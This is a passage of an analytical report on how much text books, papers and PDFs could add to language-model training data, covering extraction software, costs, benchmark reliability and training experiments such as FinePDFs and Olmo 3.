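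Educating Silicon estimates that there are about 20 trillion tokens of private code, compared with less than 1 trillion of public code. It gives no estimate for companies' internal reports and memos, except to say that they are small compared with email. If they amounted to a hundredth of the email total, they would still contain 12 trillion tokens. This category would include the engineer's report on a dam's foundations, so the most distinctive technical documents may be missing from all of these counts.

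### Documents compared with the web

The comparison depends mainly on which books are included. Articles, patents, US court filings and Google's scanned books add up to 8.7 trillion tokens. Replacing Google's books with every unique book raises this to 24.9 trillion. Adding 10 trillion for web PDFs gives totals of about 19 and 35 trillion. A small amount of text is counted twice, because some of the PDFs are articles. The table shows these totals as a percentage of the good text on the web.

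| Estimate of good web text | Tokens | Documents with Google's scanned books | Documents with every book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of raw text is usable | 204 trillion | 9% | 17% |
| Midpoint | 102 trillion | 18% | 34% |
| 10% of raw text is usable | 51 trillion | 37% | 68% |
| FineWeb's share, fully deduplicated | 30 trillion | 62% | 116% |

A reasonable central estimate is that documents hold a fifth to a third as much text as the good part of the web. The range is wide, from less than a tenth as much to slightly more. The highest figures are probably too high, because they compare strictly filtered web text with unfiltered books and filings. *The German Commons* reports that filtering and deduplication removed about half of its original 305 billion tokens. If the same share were removed from all the documents except web PDFs, the central estimate would fall to between 14% and 22%.

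Existing datasets give similar ratios of PDF text to web text when both have been fully deduplicated. Foppiano reports about 1.19 trillion tokens for the English part of FinePDFs, which is only 8% of FineWeb's headline size but 30 to 40% of its unique text. In German, figures from Idahl and colleagues imply 134.5 billion tokens in FinePDFs and 381.5 billion in FineWeb2, a ratio of 35%. On the academic websites, PDFs had 84.9 billion tokens and web pages 229.6 billion, a ratio of 37%. PDFs made up only 9% of those documents, so counting files would have badly understated how much text they held.

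The ratio varies widely by subject. Idahl and colleagues had a model label each document by type. In German, FinePDFs had 42.6 billion tokens labelled as academic research, almost twice the 22.3 billion in FineWeb2. But the university websites supplied a further 53.6 billion such tokens from ordinary web pages, compared with 34 billion from PDFs. The label may be too broad, because it covers 60% of all German pages on those sites. If the labels are roughly right, a developer who wants more German academic text could get most of it from ordinary web pages by crawling university sites more thoroughly.

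Better extraction would directly make available only part of the 35 trillion tokens in documents. Books account for 21 trillion, and the main obstacle to using them, as with court filings, is access. File format is plausibly the main obstacle for web PDFs and some academic papers, which total about 10 trillion tokens, or a tenth of the central estimate for good web text. Hugging Face has already extracted 3 trillion of those tokens.

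## What it takes to get text out of a PDF or a scan

Most of the text in web PDFs is now cheap to extract. Transcribing every PDF that Hugging Face collected from Common Crawl would cost a developer roughly three million dollars. Accuracy is the harder problem, because software still gets some pages wrong, and the newest software makes mistakes that read like good text.

### How a PDF stores text

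A PDF specifies where a printer or screen should draw each character. Ai2 gives the title of its olmOCR paper as an example. The file places the "o" 70.9 points from the left edge of the page and 709.5 points above the bottom (a point is 1/72 of an inch). It places the "l" at the same height, 86.5 points from the left, and the "m" at 93.6. The file also gives each letter's font and size, but it doesn't mark the letters as a word or the line as a title.

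Software therefore has to work out the words from the gaps between letters. If it misjudges the gaps, it can produce strings such as "A t t h e S how", an example from Hugging Face's instructions for grading extracted text.

Reading order is harder to recover. Suppose a page has two columns. The first two lines on the left are "The dam stands on" and "limestone, which leaks." The first two on the right, at the same heights, are "Engineers measured" and "the pressure each year." A program that reads from top to bottom and left to right gets "The dam stands on Engineers measured limestone, which leaks. the pressure each year." Reading the characters in the order the file stores them may work better, but that order depends on the program that made the PDF.

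A program has to identify the kind of block on the page before it can choose the reading order. When text is set in two columns, an empty strip runs down the middle of the page and each side should be read separately. A table also has empty strips between its columns, but it usually needs to be read across. The program also has to keep page numbers and footnotes out of the middle of a sentence that continues on the next page.

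PDFs can include tags that label headings and paragraphs and give the reading order, but many files don't have them. *A case study in PDF forensics* (Wyatt, 2025) examined the first 4,085 PDFs that the US Department of Justice released from its files on Jeffrey Epstein and found that none had tags. The ones Wyatt sampled were scans and photographs.

A scanned file may already contain OCR text, stored invisibly behind the picture of the page. Wyatt discusses one file from which he could extract only some garbled OCR and the identification number stamped on each page. With a file like this, extraction software may find the stored text and therefore not read the picture.

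### Three ways to extract the text

The method that takes the least computing power is to read the embedded characters and reassemble them with simple rules. For instance, large type is probably a heading, and lines close together probably belong to the same paragraph. This works well for plain, single-column pages, but it fails on scans and often scrambles tables, formulas and complicated layouts.

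A second method uses a small model to detect the page's layout and mark blocks such as paragraphs, tables and captions. Software then assigns the embedded text to these blocks and puts them in order. It can also send tables and formulas to specialised programs. Hugging Face found that this method preserves structure better, but the software can still get the reading order wrong or break words apart.

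The third method replaces most of this processing with a vision-language model, which takes an image of the page and writes out the text. It handles columns, tables and formulas best, and it works on scans. However, because it generates text by predicting what is likely to come next, it can produce names, tables or whole pages that aren't in the document.

The processor times in the table come from Hugging Face's test on 1,519 pages. The costs in the first three rows assume a processor core costs 5 cents an hour. The other costs are Ai2's estimates from early 2025, which assume a fifth of pages need a second attempt.

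| Software | Method | Time per page | Cost per million pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyMuPDF | Embedded text | 0.0045 seconds | $0.06 |
| PyMuPDF4LLM | Embedded text, with more structure | 0.19 seconds | $2.60 |
| Docling, layout step only | Layout first | 1.4 seconds | $19 |
| MinerU | Layout first, on a GPU | 2.7 seconds | $596 |
| olmOCR | Page transcription, on a GPU | 0.26 seconds | $190 |
| GPT-4o, in batches | Page transcription | not given | $6,240 |

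The differences within a method are as large as those between methods. MinerU costs three times as much as olmOCR because it runs several models on each page, so transcribing the page is not always the expensive choice. (Ai2 made this comparison to promote its own software, but Hugging Face's experience supports the olmOCR figure. A similar model transcribed about five pages a second on one H100 GPU, which would cost about $150 per million pages at the rental price Ai2 uses.)

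### How olmOCR works

Most PDFs are created digitally and already contain the right characters, which transcription from a picture alone ignores. Ai2 designed olmOCR to use both the embedded text and a picture of each page. The software extracts blocks of text with their positions and adds them to the model's prompt, up to 6,000 characters per page. The picture is at most 1,024 pixels on its longer side. A typical prompt has about 1,000 tokens for the picture and 1,800 for the embedded text.

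When given only an image of the page, the models that Ai2 tried tended to complete unfinished sentences, and they invented longer passages when the image was unclear. Adding the text embedded in the PDF made this much less common. A scan has no embedded text, so the model has to rely on the image alone, and the risk of invented text is probably greatest for these documents.

To train the model, Ai2 first had GPT-4o transcribe 266,135 pages from about 105,000 documents. Nearly 250,000 of the pages came from PDFs on the web and the rest from scanned public-domain books. Before transcribing a page, GPT-4o had to report its language, its orientation and whether it contained a table, so that the transcription would take the whole page into account. Ai2 then trained a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters to reproduce the transcriptions. Its output matched GPT-4o's on 87.5% of words on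 average. Two runs of GPT-4o on the same page matched on 95.4%, so some of the disagreement came from random variation in GPT-4o's output.

The most common failure was endless repetition of a word, line or paragraph. The software detects when the output gets too long and tries again with a setting that makes the output more random. If a page keeps failing, the software uses the embedded text instead.

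Ai2 also asked 11 of its own researchers and engineers to compare olmOCR's output with that of three other programs. They clearly preferred olmOCR, but they expressed a preference in only 452 of 2,000 comparisons. They skipped the rest because the two outputs were too similar or the pair was invalid. If similarity was the usual reason, good extraction programs gave much the same result on most pages, and the choice between them mattered mainly for a minority of difficult pages.

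Ai2's *olmOCR 2* describes a second version, released in October 2025. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Ai2 used Claude Sonnet 4 to rebuild 2,186 difficult pages as web pages, so that Ai2 knew the exact text and structure of each one. It then used these pages to generate 30,381 automatic tests, which checked, for example, whether a transcription preserved an equation or a table's structure. The model transcribed each page 28 times, and training favoured the attempts that passed more tests. Building this training set cost 12 cents a page, or about $260 in total.

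The new version reads tables and columns better, and it correctly reads a date that earlier versions misread in a handwritten letter by Abraham Lincoln. It costs less than $2 per 10,000 pages, about the same as before.

### What the benchmark scores measure

Two tests dominate comparisons of extraction software. One is Ai2's olmOCR-Bench, which has 1,400 PDF pages and over 7,000 pass-or-fail checks, according to the *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026). Ai2's own model, olmOCR 2, scored 82.4, almost four points higher than the previous release. Ai2 trained the model with the same kind of checks that the benchmark uses. It kept the test pages out of training, but practice with the format probably still raised the score.

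A year later, the leading scores were only a little higher. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) lists a published score of 85.8 for Chandra-OCR-2, a model with about 4 billion parameters. When OCRia's developers ran the same model with a fixed image size of 1,288 pixels, it scored 81.2, while their own model scored 83.5. That 4.6-point drop is larger than the differences between most of the leading systems, so a small lead on this test is weak evidence that one system is better than another.

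The choice of which checks to include in the score can matter even more. LightOnOCR-2-1B's developers reported an average of 83.2 after leaving out the checks on page headers and footers, where their model scored only 19.7. Counting those checks equally with the others would lower the average to about 75. They reward software for dropping headers and footers, which suits training data, but someone transcribing an archive might want to keep them.

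OmniDocBench is the other common test. Version 1.6 covers 1,651 pages of ten document types in five language categories, according to the *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026). The overall score averages the accuracy of the text, formulas and tables. It leaves out reading order, which the test also measures, so a system could mix up two columns without lowering its score much. In the *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026), TeleOCR has the highest score, 96.87, and Xiaomi's own system scores 96.83.

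The systems that score this high do much worse on other tests. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares many of them on PureDocBench, which has 1,475 pages in three forms: clean, digitally degraded, and photographed or otherwise recaptured.

| System | OmniDocBench v1.6 | PureDocBench, clean pages | PureDocBench, all forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-OCR-0 | 96.8 | 79.5 | 74.6 |
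| OvisOCR3 | 96.7 | 85.9 | 82.3 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 96.3 | 70.5 | 65.4 |
| GLM-OCR | 95.2 | 68.7 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.7 | 83.3 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | 90.3 | 55.5 | 49.5 |

Most of the drop already appears on clean pages, so bad photographs can't explain most of it. PureDocBench may have harder pages, but Qwen3.8-Max, a general-purpose model, loses far less than most of the specialised systems. This suggests that developers have partly tuned the specialised systems to the kind of page in OmniDocBench. OvisOCR3 does best on PureDocBench, but these are its developers' own results.

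Scores on both benchmarks also barely reflect how serious a mistake is. On a long page, one wrong digit in a dosage hardly changes a score based on the share of matching characters. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test meant to correct this, using 4,317 pages that include forms and charts. Its scoring rules aim to take at least ten points off an otherwise correct page for one error that could mislead a reader. On one page, Mistral's OCR software invented a table of percentages. An older measure gave the page 98.6 out of 100, the same score it gave a correct transcription, while the new measure gave it 58.7.

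LlamaParse scores highest on ParseBench-2, at 90.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 85.7, and the best model with publicly available weights scores 77.1. LlamaIndex, which makes LlamaParse, also built the test and decided which errors count as serious, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. Regardless of the ranking, the example of the invented table shows that a system may make a bad mistake and still score near 99 on an older measure.

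### How Hugging Face built FinePDFs

FinePDFs is the best public record of what happens when someone extracts PDFs in bulk. In one crawl from early 2023, 25.6% of the PDFs were truncated, compared with about 2% of HTML pages, so Hugging Face began by looking for complete copies. (Its account carries the date 6 January 2025, but it describes tests from May 2025 and cites the December 2025 report on Olmo 3. It probably dates from January 2026.)

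| Stage | Files |
|---|---|
| Truncated PDFs to download again | 303 million |
| Files retrieved | 162 million |
| Retrieved files that passed the file-type check | 137 million |
| All PDFs after removing corrupt files and exact copies | 1.29 billion |
| Files sent for OCR | 369 million |
| Files processed successfully by either method | 1.23 billion |
| Files in the final dataset | 475 million |

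The retrieved files alone took up 826 terabytes, so storing and moving PDFs costs money too. At one point the team found that its downloads were passing through an expensive part of Amazon's network, and it had to move the work to other machines.

To save GPU time, the team trained a small classifier to decide from eight random pages of each document whether it needed OCR. The classifier was better than the alternatives but not very accurate, with an F1 score of 0.71 (a measure that combines missed scans and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). The team set it to catch as many scans as the budget allowed. Among the files the team labelled to train and test it, about 10% of the complete PDFs and 36% of the truncated ones needed OCR. If those rates held across the whole collection, only about 170 million files needed OCR, so more than half of the 369 million sent to the GPUs may have gone there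 unnecessarily.

The other 918 million files went through Docling on ordinary processors. About 1% of these failed, compared with 14% of the files sent for OCR. The files sent to Docling were chosen because they were easier to read, so the comparison doesn't show that Docling is more reliable. The OCR failures meant losing about 51 million files, most of which couldn't have been read without OCR.

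The OCR model, called RolmOCR, also invented text. When a page was blank or mostly pictures, it sometimes wrote a fluent but unrelated paragraph. On a page with only decorative handwriting, it wrote about a "network of connections" that stood for social and economic relationships. The team noticed that these paragraphs always began with "The". It searched for pages whose extracted text began that way, had a second vision-language model check whether the pages were blank or only pictures, and removed the invented text.

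This problem affected about 0.1% of pages. At that rate, a billion pages would include a million with invented text. The team could find these pages easily only because the invented text began the same way on each. The 0.1% excludes smaller inventions on pages with real text, which nobody counted.

Much of the later work was ordinary cleaning, such as removing page numbers, repeated headers and stray chart labels. Removing exact text duplicates cut the 583 million English documents to 364 million, a spam filter cut them to 313 million, and removing near-duplicates left 207 million. Much of the spam consisted of files that promised a free book but contained only a few real pages. Most of the discarded files were therefore duplicates, which better extraction would not have saved.

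One measurement suggests that the extraction was far from clean. Hugging Face trained a model to grade the English text from 0, for any garbled characters, to 3, for a clean result. Keeping only text that scored at least 2.5 would have removed 64% of the collection. However, the grading is very strict. A few stray spaces lower the grade by a point, and one garbled string lowers it to 0. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with Hynek Kydlíček's remark that extraction is solved in about 98% of cases. Selecting text by this grade also hardly improved the models the team trained, so many of the flaws were probably harmless for training.

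### The price of a trillion tokens

If a page has 600 tokens, a trillion tokens fill about 1.7 billion pages. olmOCR could transcribe them for about $320,000, and GPT-4o in batches for about $10 million. A thousand H100 GPUs, each processing five pages a second, would finish in about four days. The table shows several other options, using the processor price assumed above and the 2026 prices that Doulcet and colleagues report.

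| Software | Price per page | Price per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Docling, layout step only | 0.002 cents | $32,000 |
| olmOCR | 0.019 cents | $320,000 |
| LlamaParse, low-cost setting | 0.4 cents | $6.7 million |
| GPT-4o in batches, early 2025 | 0.62 cents | $10.4 million |
| LlamaParse, best setting | 2.8 cents | $47 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.5 cents | $108 million |

The assumption of 600 tokens a page may be slightly high. The average document in FinePDFs has about 6,300 tokens, and the average file in CCpdf, an earlier collection from the same archive, had 13 pages. Dividing the two gives an estimate of about 480 tokens a page, which would raise the olmOCR price to about $400,000. Discarded files affect the price more. Only about 37% of the files that Hugging Face processed ended up in FinePDFs, so at 600 tokens a page, a developer who transcribes everything might pay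 about $860,000 per trillion tokens kept.

By the same figures, the archive's 1.29 billion PDFs have about 17 billion pages, at 13 pages each, and olmOCR could transcribe all of them for around $3.2 million. This is slightly more than Ai2 spent on computing for its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, but trivial for a frontier laboratory. The price of ordinary extraction therefore helps explain why open developers neglected PDFs, but not why a frontier laboratory would.

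A lab could also afford to use better software on the difficult pages. If 2% of pages needed Claude Opus 5.5, processing them would add about $2.2 million to the cost of each trillion tokens. But those pages are hard to find, because software usually gives no indication that it has misread a table.

### What stays hard

Tables still often cause trouble, especially for cheap software. The rules that Hugging Face used to extract tables from born-digital PDFs frequently misaligned the columns or lost the headings, which can turn a correct number into a false statement. Tables that continue on the next page are even harder. Xia and colleagues built a test with 491 pairs of pages that needed joining. MinerU2.5-Pro, a widely used system, recognised only 43% of them, while OvisOCR3 recognised 98%. The test is the developers' own, but the gap is large enough to suggest that software developed since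 Hugging Face processed its files can recover some of this information.

Scores vary even more for charts, ranging from 1.2 to 92.6 on ParseBench-2, partly because some programs describe a chart in words and leave out its data. A developer who wants the measurements in engineering reports would have to choose the software carefully and pay for it.

Printed formulas cause much less trouble than they used to, with the best systems scoring about 98 on OmniDocBench. Handwritten formulas are harder, and OvisOCR3 got 76 out of 100 right in one test. Old documents also remain difficult. Old scans appear to be Chandra-OCR-2's weakest category on olmOCR-Bench, at 51.1, and it scored above 80 in every other category. Letters, laboratory notebooks and typewritten reports from before the 1980s are therefore among the most likely places to find text that software still can't read reliably.

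For less common scripts, the obstacle seems to be a lack of training examples more than the scripts themselves. *Cross-Temporal Sinhala OCR* (2026) tested software on real documents in Sinhala, the main language of Sri Lanka. Surya, a general OCR program, got 8.8% of characters wrong, and Google's paid service got 2.1% wrong. A model with about a billion parameters that the researchers had trained further on Sinhala got 1.05% wrong, which still left a mistake in about one word in 18. Its character error rate was 1.7% on pages from the 1980s and 0.6% on recent ones.

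Models can also improve quickly at reading non-Latin scripts. On a test with 17 language categories, OvisOCR2 scored 80 on Latin scripts and 56 on others. Three months later, OvisOCR3 scored about 90 and 88. But in *Ancient-Bench* (2026), which tests the reading of historical Chinese texts, Kimi K2.6 scored 90 out of 100 on printed editions and under 9 on inscriptions on oracle bones, the oldest known Chinese writing. These inscriptions matter to historians, but there are far too few of them to affect the supply of training data.

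The most worrying errors read fluently. Older OCR software turned a bad page into strings of symbols, which a simple filter could detect and remove. A vision-language model is more likely to produce a plausible sentence with the wrong name or number, and someone who sees only the text can't tell. For a born-digital PDF, a developer can compare the transcription with the embedded characters and flag any number that appears in only one of them, but this check isn't possible for a scan.

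A developer could transcribe each scan with several models and look for disagreements. Three passes at olmOCR's price would still be cheap, at $570 per million pages. But models are often trained on one another's transcriptions, as olmOCR was on GPT-4o's, so they may make the same mistakes. Asking another model to choose the better transcription is also unreliable. When Doulcet and colleagues showed Claude Haiku 5.5 a page and two faulty transcriptions of it, it chose the one with the more serious error 29% of the time.

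## What document text adds to a model

Cheap extraction is worth paying for only if document text improves a model more than other text would. This comparison can be expressed as an exchange rate, the number of web tokens that would improve a model as much as one document token. The rate matters because there is less document text than web text. FinePDFs has 3 trillion tokens and FineWeb has 15 trillion, so a document token would have to be worth five web tokens for adding FinePDFs to help as much as doubling the web text.

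The experiments so far don't measure this rate directly. Most keep the number of tokens fixed, change the kind of text, and compare test scores. The rate also depends on which web text a developer would otherwise use, because a page from the best tenth of the web is worth more than an average page.

### Cleaner text from the same papers

Ai2 tested whether better extraction of the same documents produces a better model. It started with peS2o, which has about 58 billion tokens from academic PDFs. An older program, Grobid, had extracted this text, and simple rules had cleaned it. The researchers collected the original PDFs and transcribed them again with olmOCR. They then took a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model that had not yet gone through mid-training and trained two copies of it, one on 50 billion tokens of the old version and the other on 50 billion tokens of the new one, while lowering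 the learning rate to zero.

| Test | Task | Grobid text | olmOCR text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 61.1 | 61.1 | 0 |
| ARC Challenge | School science questions | 75.0 | 76.4 | +1.4 |
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic with facts from a passage | 42.3 | 43.7 | +1.4 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible ending for an everyday scene | 57.4 | 62.6 | +5.2 |
| Natural Questions | Factual questions from Google users | 29.4 | 29.1 | −0.3 |
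| WinoGrande | Working out which person or thing a sentence means | 58.3 | 58.0 | −0.3 |
| Average | | 53.9 | 55.2 | +1.3 |

HellaSwag accounts for about 70% of the improvement, although Ai2 attributes most of it to ARC Challenge and DROP. Without HellaSwag, the average would rise by only 0.4 points. HellaSwag mainly tests whether a model can tell how an ordinary description continues, and training on text full of broken sentences would plausibly make it worse at that. Scores on MMLU and Natural Questions, the two tests that depend most on factual knowledge, hardly changed. Cleaner extraction therefore seems to have improved the model's command of language more than its knowledge.

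The papers may still hold useful knowledge. Both copies of the model trained on the same papers, and Grobid had presumably kept most of the facts in them. The model had probably also seen peS2o during pretraining, since it was Ai2's usual source of papers before Olmo 3. Testing what the papers themselves add would require comparing a model trained on them with one that wasn't. The results also don't include a measure of how much scores vary between runs, so the smaller changes could be noise.

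Better extraction of ordinary web pages has about the same effect. *Dripper* (2025) describes a small language model that extracts the main content from a page's HTML. A one-billion-parameter model trained on 63 billion tokens of this text averaged about 1.1 points higher across 13 tests than one trained on the output of Trafilatura, an established extractor. It scored 47.5% on general knowledge, compared with 45.6% for the Trafilatura model. The olmOCR result is therefore good evidence that noise in training text harms models, but it isn't evidence that PDFs contain something special.

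### PDFs compared with web pages

Hugging Face compared the two kinds of text directly by training a separate 1.67-billion-parameter model on 36 billion tokens from each dataset or mixture. It measured how much probability each model gave to the right answers on a set of tests, then ranked the datasets on each test and averaged each one's ranks across the tests.

Models trained on FinePDFs alone did about as well as models trained on the web mixture behind Hugging Face's SmolLM3. That mixture combines FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, which contain the text that classifiers rated best in a much larger crawl, while FinePDFs was only lightly filtered. An ordinary PDF token was therefore about as useful as a carefully selected web token, and presumably more useful than an average one. In other languages, Hugging Face compared PDFs with its general web dataset, FineWeb2, after training on 99 billion tokens.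 PDFs did better in every language tested except Russian.

The team also replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the web mixture with PDFs. With the right share of PDFs, the mixture beat Nemotron-CC v2, which the team considered the best existing dataset. Neither the PDFs nor the web pages did so alone, so they seem to complement each other. The first PDF tokens added to a mixture help more than the web tokens they replace, but the last ones help less. FinePDFs-Edu, the most educational tenth of the PDFs, beat Nemotron-CC v2 without any web text, and a mixture with 25% FinePDFs-Edu ranked first in the whole comparison.

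It is hard to tell how large these advantages are, because a dataset that leads every test by a tenth of a point gets the same average rank as one that leads by ten points. Some of the benefit may also come simply from mixing datasets, since Hugging Face had already found that combining FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, both web text, helped. Going by the chart's labels, the comparison used Nemotron-CC's medium and medium-high quality text, not its high-quality text, which might have been harder to beat.

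*It's All Training* (2026) reports a less favorable result for PDFs, using models with 600 million parameters. One was trained on the 130 billion English tokens of FinePDFs-Edu for about 1.2 epochs, and another on the 9 billion tokens of English Wikipedia for about 17. After further training to answer questions, both trailed a model trained on synthetic text by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 points on open questions. The PDFs did about as well as Wikipedia, which has a fourteenth of the text. But both models scored 24 to 26% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, so they were too weak to show which text taught more facts.

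### What the tests leave out

Removing exact duplicates from the PDFs helped Hugging Face's models a great deal, but keeping only the cleanly extracted text made almost no difference. This is consistent with the olmOCR test, which used the same documents and changed only the quality of the text. A filter also changes which documents the model trains on, and it may discard a valuable report because of one garbled line.

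The tests themselves may be a better explanation. The most useful filter selected text suitable for teaching school pupils and improved scores while removing more than 90% of the collection. Another filter, which rated expert writing and advanced research highest, made almost no difference and lowered scores at stricter settings. Hugging Face points out that none of its tests requires graduate or expert knowledge, and it puts even MMLU at school level. A technical report could therefore teach a model a lot without raising its score on any of these tests.

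Tables show the same problem. The models scored best when the team deleted every table from the PDFs. The team suspected this was because only two of its tests involve tables, so it kept the tables and cleaned up the worst ones. A developer who followed the scores would have concluded that the tables of measurements in an engineering report, which are also among the hardest parts to extract, have no value.

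Average scores can also hide differences in coverage. *Beyond a Single Extractor* reports that datasets made with different HTML extractors score about the same, even though 61% of the pages survive filtering with only one of the extractors. *PashtoCorp* (2026) describes a collection in Pashto, a language of Afghanistan and Pakistan, in which PDFs make up 0.6% of the documents and about 7% of the words. The PDFs supply 35% of the vocabulary, or 2.2 million distinct words that appear in no other source. Some of these are probably OCR errors, since a misspelt word counts as a new one. Yet leaving out ordinary web pages, which make up half of the documents, worsened the model's predictions the most. A small set of documents can broaden a model's training data without improving its average performance much.

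### How Olmo 3 used PDFs

Olmo 3 is the largest model whose developers have published both its share of PDF text and how they chose it. Ettinger and colleagues trained many models, each with 30 million parameters, on 3 billion tokens drawn from the sources in different proportions. They fitted a formula that predicts performance on each task from the proportions and searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. The mixture could repeat a source only about four to seven times.

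| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Average uses per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| arXiv papers in LaTeX | 21 billion | 51 billion | 2.4 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |

PDFs made up 13.6% of the mix. The average PDF token was 1.5 times as likely to be included as the average web token, which is a rough sign of how much more useful it was. The search could have used several times as much PDF text, but it left a sixth of the supply unused while repeating the best web pages up to seven times. If PDF text had been far better than web text, the search should have used all of it and started repeating it, as it did with code and mathematics.

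These proportions are weak evidence about a large model. A model with 30 million parameters can't retain much of a scientific paper, so the search probably undervalued text that is useful mainly for its specialised knowledge. The trial mixtures were also centred on the natural proportions, in which PDFs make up about a tenth, so the formula was based on little data about mixtures that were mostly PDFs.

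PDFs played a smaller part in mid-training. Ettinger and colleagues had 240 billion tokens of high-quality PDF text but used only 5 billion, which made up 5% of the mix. They say they kept some web and PDF text so that the data would not change too abruptly from pretraining. Their gains came from other sources. For example, web pages from selected scientific and educational sites raised scores by about two points each on science questions, other multiple-choice questions and mathematics. Five billion tokens of quiz questions that a model wrote from Reddit discussions raised MMLU from 55.6 to 58.8 but slightly lowered a mathematics score.

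Another useful comparison is between Olmo 3 and Olmo 2, whose only source of academic PDFs was peS2o. The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 was pretrained on roughly 750 billion tokens of PDF text, about 13 times the size of peS2o. At the end of pretraining it scored 71.7 on MMLU, compared with 72.3 for Olmo 2, which had trained on a trillion more tokens in total. At 7 billion parameters, Olmo 3 scored 62.3 and Olmo 2 scored 59.8, but at that size Olmo 3 had trained on more tokens. So much else changed between the two models that the comparison can't isolate the effect of PDFs, but it does make it unlikely that a large supply of academic text greatly improves a model's performance on exam questions.

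### Books and long documents

Copyright makes books harder to study openly, but there is some evidence that they help models. *Stacked from One* (2026) reports that models predicted text worse when their continued pretraining left out Books3, a collection of pirated books that Anthropic also downloaded. The paper suggests that books are better organised and less noisy than other sources. However, the test texts were old books and scientific and mathematical writing, so part of the benefit may come from training on similar material.

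A model may be able to reproduce some of what makes books useful. In *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) grouped related documents, had a model plan a table of contents for each group, and generated whole textbooks. When these replaced real books in a mid-training mix, the average score rose by 1.09 points. The synthetic books also beat separate rewrites of the same source documents by 1.17 points. Sections from unrelated books, joined to the same total length, did worse than the coherent books. A book's organisation seems to matter as well as its length, but developers can get both without buying real books.

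Long documents also help extend a model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. Developers usually pretrain on short passages and lengthen the window later. The later stage requires texts in which one page depends on another many pages earlier, and few web pages are long enough. The median document in FinePDFs has about 5,300 characters (some 1,300 tokens), about twice the median in the web datasets that Hugging Face compared. The difference is much greater among the longest documents. The longest 5% of PDFs have more than about 68,000 characters, while the longest 5% of documents in the web datasets start at 11,000 to 13,000. Common Crawl's old size limit mostly affected these long PDFs, so the text that Foppiano found missing was probably some of the most useful for extending context windows.

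Ettinger and colleagues used long PDFs to extend Olmo 3's context window from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. About a third of the tokens in this stage came from these PDFs, and the rest came from the shorter mid-training texts. On RULER, which tests whether a model can find and count items in long inputs, their PDFs worked better than the data from other published recipes. Adding synthetic questions about the documents improved the results further. However, in short trials, a mix with two-thirds long documents lowered performance on ordinary tasks by 2.5 points, compared with 0.8 points for a mix with one-third.

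Extending a model's context window is probably the clearest use for PDFs, but it doesn't require many of them. The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 used about 34 billion tokens of long documents, out of roughly 600 billion available in PDFs of more than 8,000 tokens, and none of the documents it used was longer than about 65,000 tokens. DeepSeek used 840 billion tokens to extend the window of its V3.1 model, one of the largest efforts that Ettinger and colleagues list. If a third of those tokens had come from long documents, the open PDF collection would still have been twice as large as necessary. A shortage is more likely for windows of a million tokens, since only about 12,000 of the PDFs are that long.

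### Whether filtered web text is enough

In 2023, Guilherme Penedo and other researchers published RefinedWeb, a dataset for the Falcon language models. They used only web pages, which they filtered and deduplicated thoroughly. They found that models trained on these pages did better than models trained on curated collections, including the Pile, which contains books, papers and court opinions. This result gives reason to question whether extracting text from PDFs is worth the effort.

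Later work narrows this finding but doesn't overturn it. RefinedWeb shows that good web text can replace a mixed collection, while Hugging Face asked whether PDFs improve web text that is already good. The older collections had also gone through less filtering and deduplication, which put their documents at a disadvantage. FinePDFs removed much of that disadvantage and matched selected web text. The stronger conclusion that some people drew from RefinedWeb, that documents have nothing to add, no longer seems right.

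The advantage of documents may come partly from their subjects, which a developer can also find on the web. Ettinger and colleagues rebalanced the topics in their web text without adding new documents, greatly increasing the share of science and software. A one-billion-parameter model then improved on average and got worse on only 13 of 54 tasks. The FinePDFs comparison doesn't control for subject, so it can't show whether a PDF on bridge design teaches a model more than a web page on bridge design. A comparison that did would be much better evidence that the documents themselves matter.

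### From small models to frontier models

Training one of the FinePDFs test models took about 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations. A compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters would take about 360,000 times as many, based on Hoffmann and colleagues' projection. Small models are useful for finding damaged text and for choosing between similar datasets, which is how developers mostly use them. They are less reliable for estimating how much a kind of text is worth to a frontier laboratory, and the estimates could be too high or too low.

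Small experiments probably undervalue documents in one respect, because they never run short of good web text. A FinePDFs test uses 36 billion tokens, less than 3% of FineWeb-Edu, so each PDF token replaces a fresh token from the best part of the web. A run of 30 trillion tokens uses up that part, so a PDF token instead replaces one from a worse, repeated or synthetic page and should be relatively more useful. Large models can also retain rare facts that small models would not, and documents are a good source of these.

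Some of the measured gains will probably shrink in frontier models. Most of the olmOCR improvement came from HellaSwag, on which GPT-4 already scored about 95% in 2023, so a frontier model has little left to gain there. A large model has also already learned common knowledge from many web pages and doesn't need textbooks for it. Gains in small models may not carry over to larger ones. Training on mathematics problems helped the small Llama 3 model but not the flagship, though a low learning rate may have been the reason in that case.

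For the abilities that standard tests measure, the evidence is consistent with a document token being worth one to two tokens of good web text. This is a guess based mainly on the FinePDFs ranks and the Olmo 3 mix, and a frontier laboratory's own figure could be quite different. Such a ratio makes less sense for facts that appear in only one document. A laboratory could test how much such facts matter by adding a few billion tokens of technical reports to one of two otherwise identical mid-training runs, then asking both models questions that working engineers need to answer.

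## What locked documents change in scaling forecasts

Adding every book, article, patent and US court filing to the supply of training text would probably postpone a shortage by two to six months. Those documents hold perhaps a quarter as much text as the good part of the web. Each token from them seems to be worth one or two web tokens for the abilities that standard tests measure. The delay would be short because the demand for text multiplies every year and the documents would enlarge the supply only once.

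### How Epoch AI projects demand

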